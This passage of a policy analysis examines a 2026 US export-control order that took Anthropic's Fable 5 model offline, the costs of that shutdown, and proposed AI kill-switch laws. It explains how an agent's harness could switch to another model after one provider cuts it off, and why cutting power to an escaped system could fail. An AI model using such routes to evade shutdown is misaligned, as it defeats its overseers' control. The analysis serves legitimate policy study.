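### Hours to withdraw, weeks to restore

Fable 5 was offline for more than 18 days, roughly a hundred times as long as Anthropic took to switch it off. Some of that time went into training a new safeguard, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. But Lutnick had not said what Anthropic must do to get the controls lifted, and the four House members had to ask what the criteria were and who in the administration would decide.

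In the earlier calculation about false alarms, a needless shutdown cost $1 million, and acting made sense above a 1% chance of a real emergency. If a needless shutdown instead costs $1 million a day and the models take 18 days to return, the threshold rises to about 15%. Officials who want to act on weak evidence therefore need a quick way to undo a mistake.

The order also hindered people it was meant to protect. A group of security experts led by Alex Stamos wrote that it had taken the best models away from defenders. The ban on foreign employees risked keeping out some staff who could have helped with a repair, and the government did not exempt foreign employees for Mythos 5 until 26 June.

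Some foreign customers concluded that relying on models that can be switched off is risky, which could weaken any future shutdown power. An article in Lawfare describes how the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model as free of export control risk, and how the American contractor Palantir recommended models whose weights customers can download, since nobody can withdraw those with a letter.

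### Copied weights and agents on other machines

Anthropic held the weights, ran the service and complied with the order, and everyone knew the models were Anthropic's. The case therefore provides no evidence about stopping models run from copied weights, or agents running on other people's machines.

Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't necessarily stop an agent that was using it. In *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen explains that an agent consists of a model and a harness, a small program that gives it memory and tasks. If one company cuts off the model, the harness can connect to another. The error message that Willison received on 12 June recommended using Opus 4.8, another Claude model, and an agent could have followed that advice too. To stop such an agent, several developers would have to refuse it service at about the same time, or somebody would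 have to find the machine running its harness.

The case also does not show what happens if a company refuses to comply. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American officials could not swiftly and lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped system. Realistically, they would have to go through the courts. Even a power cut might fail, since backup generators kept data centres running in two recent events when the centres lost their grid connection.

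### Who should hold the switch

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warn that lawmakers want kill switches without making clear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The June order had all three problems. Lutnick signed it, but the Treasury, the White House and the National Security Agency had also taken part. It targeted foreigners but also shut out Americans, and it gave no grounds.

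Anthropic, the company subject to the order, supports a purpose-made law that would let the government block unsafe models under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the order, Amodei proposed such a power, based on third-party assessments and with protection against political favouritism. Ted Lieu, who signed the House letter in June and introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, also argues that the government needs clear authority and a clear process.

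Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason for *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately and far more likely to use it in the wrong ways. The June case contradicts his first point for hosted models, which can go offline within hours. It supports his second point, although officials acted without a new law, and a better law might have restrained them.

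Lieu's bill probably would not have allowed the June order, because a user's jailbreak that produces a list of software flaws does not fit any of its four kinds of covered incident. If the bill had applied, officials would have had to consider gentler steps, such as moving customers to an earlier model. Export law offered only a licence requirement that depended on nationality.

The bill would probably not have produced an order sooner. Officials already had a power they could use in June, and they spent the day between Jassy's warning and the order reviewing the evidence and arguing with Anthropic. Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would also have had to consult two other officials before acting. The bill might have shortened the wait after the order, because Anthropic could have petitioned for reconsideration and received an answer, or the right to go to court, within about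 a week. Anthropic waited two weeks for partial relief, though its petition under the bill might have been denied.

Officials in a hurry could bypass a narrower law unless Congress also limited their power to impose export controls. Ten days before the order, the White House had chosen a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release. Officials instead used export controls, which Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls the "fastest and least answerable instrument" available.
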